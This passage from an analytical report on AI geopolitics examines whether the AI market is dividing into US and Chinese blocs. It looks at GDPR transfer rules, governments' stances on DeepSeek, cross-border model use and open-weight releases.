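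If the reports are right, this is good evidence against a European bloc. Governments that won't name China in a security law are unlikely to build a separate AI market that excludes it. Their reluctance also leaves more of the screening to privacy law, because the GDPR's adequacy decisions already sort countries partly by their surveillance laws, without any minister having to call China a threat.

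The Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments from November 2025, included planned changes to the GDPR that could have loosened that sorting a little. They would have made the definition of personal data depend on who holds the data. Coded records might then not have counted as personal data for a recipient that couldn't reasonably identify anyone. TikTok could have tried that argument for the coded data its staff in China see.

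The Council's May 2026 draft deleted this new definition, along with a provision that would have made it easier to justify using personal data for AI, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). IAPP's *EU member states leaked digital omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* reports that the EU's data protection bodies had warned the definition would increase legal uncertainty. Governments settled their position on 21 October (Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026)) and must now agree a text with Parliament. None of these changes would have altered Chapter V, so the basic test for sending data to China looks likely to stay the same.

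### Countries that don't restrict DeepSeek

Most governments have not restricted public access to DeepSeek. They rarely explain why, because they don't have to justify leaving a service available, so any account of their reasons is partly guesswork.

One reason for DeepSeek's popularity in some countries is the lack of an alternative. OpenAI and Anthropic don't serve Russia, Belarus or Cuba, which are among the places where DeepSeek has its largest shares. Russia doesn't fit well with the idea that data law drives the pattern. It has required companies to keep Russians' personal data in databases inside the country since 2015, but it doesn't appear to have enforced this against DeepSeek, which stores its data in China. A strict data law seems to have little effect on a friendly country's app if the authorities choose not to apply it.

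Other governments want good relations with both the United States and China, or just want cheap models. In November 2025 Singapore's national AI programme released a version of Sea-Lion, its language model for Southeast Asia, built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. Earlier versions had used American models. Singapore is also a close security partner of the United States, so it does not fit in either bloc.

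### Where the division leaks

The strongest evidence against separate markets is that models move easily between the supposed blocs. Microsoft and Amazon both added DeepSeek's R1 to their clouds in the last days of January 2025, the same week Italy ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data.

American use of Chinese models has grown a lot since. *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026) cites a CNBC finding that Chinese models had taken more than 30% of American companies' tokens on OpenRouter in every week since 8 February 2026, and as much as 46% in one. OpenRouter's customers aren't typical, and token counts overstate Chinese models' share of spending because those models tend to be cheap. Still, trade on this scale would be hard to reconcile with two closed markets. Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms analyst quoted in the same article, expects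 that Washington can keep such models out of federal agencies but can't contain their wider use.

American models also reach China, though less openly. When OpenAI cut off Chinese API users in 2024, Microsoft said that eligible Chinese customers of its Azure cloud could still use OpenAI's models hosted in data centres outside China. And if the American agencies' distillation advisory is right, Chinese labs have trained on American models' output.

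Storing data locally is another way around the rules, but it works much better for foreign companies in China than for Chinese companies abroad. In 2018 Apple moved its Chinese customers' iCloud accounts to a data centre run by a company that the Guizhou provincial government owns. That satisfied Chinese law, which requires the data to be within reach of Chinese authorities. European regulators want data kept out of those authorities' reach, so TikTok's European data centres haven't settled its case while staff in China can still open some of the data.

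Chinese models get past these rules mostly because Chinese labs publish their weights, a choice no Western regulator controls. The labs could stop, and Alibaba already offers some of its strongest models, such as Qwen3-Max, only as hosted services. If DeepSeek and Moonshot did the same, a hospital in Leipzig that wanted their newest models would have to send its notes to China or persuade the developer to license a local copy. The transfer rules would then keep out the models as well as the apps, and the claim that the market is splitting into blocs would look much stronger.
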